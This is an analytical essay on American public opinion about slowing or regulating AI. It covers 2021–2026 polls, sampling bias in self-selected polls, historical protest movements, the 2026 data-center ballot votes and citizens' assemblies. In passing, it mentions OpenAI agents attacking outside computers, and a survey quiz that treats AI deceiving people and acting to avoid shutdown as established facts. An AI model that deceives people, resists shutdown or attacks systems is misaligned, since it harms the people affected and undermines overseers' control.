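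Pew Research Center, a polling organization, has asked Americans about AI every year since 2021. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share who had heard a lot about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023 and 48% in February 2026. According to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. It was still 52% in June 2026, although awareness had grown by 15 points since 2023.

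The average has held steady while age groups have moved in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2026, concern rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. Americans are more worried than people in most other countries. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, the median share who were mainly concerned was 34%, and in South Korea it was 16%.

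Public knowledge of AI is patchy. When YouGov asked Americans what "LLM" stands for, 34% chose "large language model" and 48% weren't sure. People can understand a technology without knowing its abbreviation, so asking how it works is a better test. In an August 2025 survey of 2,301 adults, discussed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% thought ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten replies. Most people seem to pick up their impressions of AI in passing. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) tracked 900 adults for a month and found that about six in ten visited a search page with an AI summary, but few visits were to in-depth content about AI.

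Misunderstanding AI can make people worry too little or too much. People who believe that a chatbot reads from a script somebody wrote will probably find it absurd that one could escape its developers' control. About one in ten Americans thinks first of robots and science fiction when thinking of AI, and may worry about those robots instead of real AI systems.

### Slow it, regulate it or stop it

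What people seem to want depends a lot on the choices a poll offers. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports the views of 5,119 adults on the pace of AI, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. Two other polls, described in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025), made people choose between caution and speed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), based on a survey of 1,330 citizens, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) cover regulation.

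| Poll | Choices | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly, at the right pace, too slowly, or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slowly | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Axios, May 2025 | Build it slowly and get it right, or quickly and accept mistakes | 77%, 23% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop it carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10, 2 in 10 |
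| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate it, the right amount, or too much | 65%, 26%, 8% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Regulate it strictly because of its risks, or minimally to promote innovation | 59%, 25% |

The two polls that asked people to choose between caution and speed produced the largest majorities. Hardly anyone likes mistakes, so the 77% result partly reflects opposition to mistakes. The questions about pace are fairer. They were asked seven months apart, and their results differ by only one point. In those months, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers and industry leaders began to call for a slowdown. These events changed the expert debate much more than they changed the public's answer.

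*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI would harm people on its own initiative, but wanted to slow its development rather than end it. AI is moving too fast in the view of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it very important that the government keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half consider competition with China very important, though it is President Trump's main reason for not slowing down.

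People want the government to regulate AI but don't trust it to do so. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. In AP-NORC's survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. So at least a third must have supported both, and among people who knew least about AI, 39% also supported unrestricted development. The survey is therefore good evidence that Americans want caution, but much weaker evidence about which policy they would choose. On "superhuman AI", 30% of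 respondents said nobody should ever develop it.

### Why a poll of 1,787 readers misleads

Live Science's *There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle* reported that 46% of readers who answered the science news site's poll wanted AI development stopped now. Another 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards, and 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. The poll drew 1,787 responses, nearly as many as AP-NORC's.

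AP-NORC chose its respondents from a panel that it had recruited at random, while Live Science's readers chose themselves. If a share f of readers want AI stopped, and they are k times as likely as the others to answer, the share of answers in favor of stopping is

fk / (fk + 1 − f)

Suppose that 15% of readers want to stop AI and are five times as likely as other readers to click. The poll would then show 47% support for stopping it, very close to the real result. A million responses would give the same figure, because more answers from the same kind of people don't remove the bias. In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* received over two million ballots in its poll and still wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election, which he won with about 61% of the vote.

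Nobody knows the values of f and k for the Live Science poll. The site's readers also aren't typical of the public, and the question was about letting AI surpass human intelligence, which is more alarming than AI in general. The poll does show that many people who care enough to answer want a halt. They matter in politics because they write letters and turn up at meetings, but their answers don't reliably show what everybody else thinks.

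### Whether information changes minds

Scientists have often assumed that people oppose a technology because they lack facts, and that explaining the facts will win them over. Critics call this the deficit model. The remedy does sometimes apply. In a survey of Americans, Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found the pattern described in their paper's title, *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*.

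Knowledge of science usually explains little about people's attitudes toward it. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum et al., 2008) combined nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found only a small link between knowing more science and liking it more. Knowledge can also divide people. When Kahan and colleagues (2012) questioned about 1,500 Americans on climate change, those who knew the most science were the most divided along cultural lines.

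Experts can lack relevant knowledge, too. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in England, and government scientists told sheep farmers that the contamination would soon fade. The scientists had relied on data from clay soils, but the hills are acidic peat, where radioactive cesium stays available to plants. Some restrictions on the farms lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they had good reasons to distrust the scientists, who had also ignored the farmers' knowledge of how sheep graze.

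People who know more about AI seem to worry about it more, which is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. Bryson Gillette gave people a quiz about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 71% thought that AI as capable as human experts should never be built, or only after someone has confirmed that it is safe and controllable, compared with 45% of low scorers. However, the quiz counted it as correct that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Knowing those two things gives people a reason to worry, so the choice of questions explains part of the link between scores and worry. People who called themselves experts were less worried, and 52% of those who work in AI supported unrestricted development. They may know more, or liking their work may influence their views. Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people much either. In the Rutgers survey, half of all Americans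 described themselves as worried about it, as did 48% of those who use it daily.

Experiments are better evidence than these comparisons because the researchers decide who gets which information. One of the largest experiments arose from a long dispute about AI. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", out of worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* examines this demand.

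*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various dangers. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than a catastrophe throughout.

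One result did fit the distraction theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, about three would look significant by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, the result fell just short of significance, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

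So the theory fails for ordinary readers over a few minutes. But the critics worried mainly about editors, legislators and funders, whose limited time and money force them to choose between subjects. The experiment doesn't test that choice, because participants can raise one rating without lowering another.

Changing a rating is also easier than getting someone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilization because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine and don't see how the threat involves them. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. Several of them work in campaigning, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in promoting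 their strategy. Their advice has a drawback if the aim is to slow frontier AI, because someone worried about losing a job may be satisfied by unemployment insurance.

### How far policy follows opinion

Governments follow public opinion more often than they defy it, but not reliably. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied 357 cases in which American opinion had changed substantially. Policy moved the same way in 43% of them, moved the opposite way in 22%, and didn't change in nearly all the rest.

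But a later study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), examined 1,779 proposed policies and found that the typical citizen's views had almost no effect of their own after accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organized interest groups. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, and that the rich got their way on 53% of those. This makes the rich look much less dominant, but it doesn't rule out the influence of organized groups, and AI companies are well organized.

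How much importance voters give an issue matters as much as how many of them agree on it. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported extending background checks to more gun sales, but a bill to do so got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Fewer voters opposed the bill than supported it, but many of the opponents would vote on that issue alone.

Support for slowing AI is currently broad but shallow, like support for background checks on gun buyers. Three older disputes show what else determines whether such a majority gets what it wants.

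In 1980 the American arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people marched for it in New York. That autumn it won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, and in polls about 70% of Americans supported it. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution for a freeze in 1983, but the Senate rejected it. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against an opponent who supported it, so many people who wanted a freeze evidently cared more about other issues.

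The nuclear freeze the peace movement wanted never happened, but Reagan did soften his language, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the movement much of the credit, while others give it to Gorbachev, who came to power after the movement had peaked. Both probably mattered, since a movement in America could make Reagan want an agreement but couldn't supply a willing partner in Moscow. People who want a global limit on AI have the same problem, because they also need a willing partner in Beijing.

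European opponents of genetically modified crops won restrictions without a partner. The first large shipments of modified soybeans reached Europe in 1996, the same year the British government, after years of reassuring the public, admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Shoppers objected to the modified food, and by 1999 major British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own brands. Several governments blocked new approvals from 1998 to 2004. The European Union now requires labels on modified food, and its farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, a type of maize grown mostly in Spain.

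The campaign clearly succeeded, partly because each shopper could act without waiting for a law and supermarkets had little to lose. But its success was local. By 2019 farmers elsewhere were growing modified crops on about 190 million hectares, and Europe still imports modified soy for animal feed. The campaign shows what public pressure can do, but it isn't evidence that the public was right, since most scientists consider the approved crops as safe to eat as others. A boycott of frontier AI would be harder because much of the revenue comes from businesses and people can't always tell which model a service uses.

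The third dispute took place in one city, Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976, a year after scientists had ended their own pause on recombinant DNA experiments, Harvard planned a laboratory there for some of the riskier ones. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held televised hearings at which famous biologists contradicted each other. The city council then stopped such work for three months, later extended the pause, and appointed a board of residents from outside the field to advise it. The board, called the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating oil business.

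The members met for more than 100 hours over about four months, questioned scientists on both sides and visited laboratories. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines, with extra precautions and a local oversight committee. The council made these recommendations law in February and also banned the most dangerous category of experiment. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, perhaps partly because companies there knew the rules.

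The board is the best of these examples of public understanding changing a decision. Its members learned the subject from people who disagreed about it, the work stopped while they learned, and the council that appointed them had legal power over the building. A city has less power over AI, because even if it refused a data center, a company could still train a model in another state and sell it in Cambridge.

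### What voters decided in November 2026

Americans used this local power on November 3, 2026, when voters opposed data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents elsewhere complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

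These votes were about land and bills. People eager for superintelligence may still object to a noisy building nearby, and some who fear it may vote for the building because it would bring the town tax revenue. The votes could still slow frontier AI, though probably not by much. If a company's computing power doubles every year and local opposition reduces it by 10%, the company reaches any given capacity about eight weeks late. The delay would be longer if refusals spread to most places with enough electricity. Reuters listed investors' worries about slower construction after the Democrats' victory among the reasons technology shares fell sharply on November 5.

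AI had less influence on the elections for Congress. The Associated Press polled about 80,000 voters (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). About four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined.

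CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), however, reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in exit polls. The two results are compatible, because a voter can consider several factors major but name only one issue as the most important. Most Republicans also opposed having a data center nearby, but most of them still voted Republican.

Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) finds that strong AI laws have become much more likely, though they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. It also finds that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes outside some local contests, so the result doesn't show that voters chose Democrats to restrain AI.

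### Panels of ordinary people

A citizens' assembly tries to do what the Cambridge board did, but with people chosen by lottery. Organizers invite residents at random, balance those who accept by age, sex and education, and give them time to hear experts and discuss the issue. Participants are still partly self-selected, but far less so than Live Science's readers. Assemblies can influence policy. In Ireland, 99 citizens considered the country's abortion ban in 2016 and 2017 and recommended ending it. A referendum followed in 2018, and 66% of voters agreed.

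Panels on AI have had smaller results.

| Panel | Participants | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| British data protection regulator, 2019 | Two juries with 36 people in total | They valued accuracy over explanations in medicine, but wanted explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The regulator's 2020 guidance took account of such differences. |
| Meta, 2023 | About 1,500 people in four countries | Meta said that their views on how chatbots should behave would inform its work, without committing to follow them. |
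| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules they favored, and later added one principle, on disability, to the rules for Claude. |
| Belgian government, 2024 | 60 residents | They sent recommendations to European leaders, who had already settled the main terms of the EU's AI law the previous December. |

The British juries and the American panel each led to identifiable changes because they advised organizations that could act on their own. But both dealt with how AI should behave, not how powerful it should become. A panel on AI's power would need a sponsor with power over frontier training, and preferably a pause in that training while the panel worked. No government or company has offered a panel both.

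A panel could help even without that power. Legislators who know only that 64% of people think AI is moving too fast don't know what those people would give up to slow it. Residents who had spent several weekends studying the trade-offs could tell them. The result might disappoint whoever proposed the panel, as Cambridge's residents disappointed those who expected them to ban the research.

### How public attention could backfire

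Attention to AI could split the public along party lines. So far AI divides Americans less than most issues do, but the gap is still large. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled various issues better. The parties differed by 65 points on AI regulation, the smallest gap in the survey, compared with about 75 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

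Partisanship is already changing how people answer some survey questions about AI. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats doubted that the government could regulate AI. By 2026, doubt had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. Good Morning America suggests that this may be because the presidency changed parties, which seems right, since nothing about the regulators' competence explains why the parties swapped places. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The parties also split over climate change. In the late 1990s, their voters held similar views on whether it had begun, but ten years later they were far apart.

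Companies can also spend money to change the outcome. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Transformer judges that, despite this funding, the industry's groups did poorly in the midterms and groups favoring safety did well. Such spending may work better on people who have not thought much about AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, those who knew least were the only group to pick the companies developing advanced AI as their first choice to make decisions about it.

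A company could also satisfy public concern with words alone. Nearly everyone wants AI "under human control", and the leading companies all say they want it too. If voters reward companies for saying this and don't ask what they would have to stop doing, companies will say it without changing what they do.

Finally, publicity about AI's power can attract competitors. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. About 280 million people in China watched, according to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials might well have written the plan without AlphaGo's victories. Still, warnings that AI could give its owner enormous power may prompt a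 government to build it faster.

### When people think it is too late

Fatalism might keep this concern from having any effect. Most of the readers who commented on Live Science's poll thought it was already too late to delay superintelligence. "It is too late, thank God I am old," one wrote. But people can expect something without accepting it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 75% thought that companies would develop AI as capable as human experts, and only 15% thought that something would prevent it. People with high knowledge scores were the most likely to expect such AI, at 86%, and also the most likely to oppose it under present conditions.

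Experiments on other topics suggest that people's attitude to a change depends on how certain it seems. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told people about a plan to lower speed limits. Relative to a comparison group, people liked the plan more if they read that it would definitely happen, and less if they read that it would probably happen but might not. People seem to accept a restriction more readily when they think it can't be avoided. If they react to AI the same way, telling them that its future is already decided could make them like that future more, while telling them that it is likely but avoidable could make them fight it.

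Both sides of the debate seem to sense that people are less likely to act if they think the outcome is inevitable. The founders of Mechanize tell readers that the only choice is whether to hurry AI's development. Aguirre, whose institute wants a halt to AI that improves itself, said in September 2026 that world leaders' calls for action should dispel the idea that disaster is inevitable. But campaigners who describe the danger as overwhelming may also persuade people to give up.

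Fatalism seems to go with inaction. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined many studies of protest and other collective action, and found that people who believed their group could succeed were more likely to take part, with a correlation of about 0.34. Taking part can also make people more hopeful, which may explain some of the correlation.

Even a little fatalism can have a large effect when people wait for each other to act. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes how this happens. Suppose 100 residents are deciding whether to go to a public hearing. The first will go alone, the second will go if one other person does, the third if two others do, and so on, so all 100 go. If the second resident becomes slightly more pessimistic and waits for two others to go first, only the first resident goes, even though just one person's attitude has changed.

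People also misjudge how many others agree with them. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that 66 to 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, but Americans on average guessed 37 to 43%. If people make the same mistake about AI, publishing a good survey could make them more willing to act. A resident who reads that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast can expect many people at the hearing to agree, though the survey doesn't measure how many of the 64% will attend.
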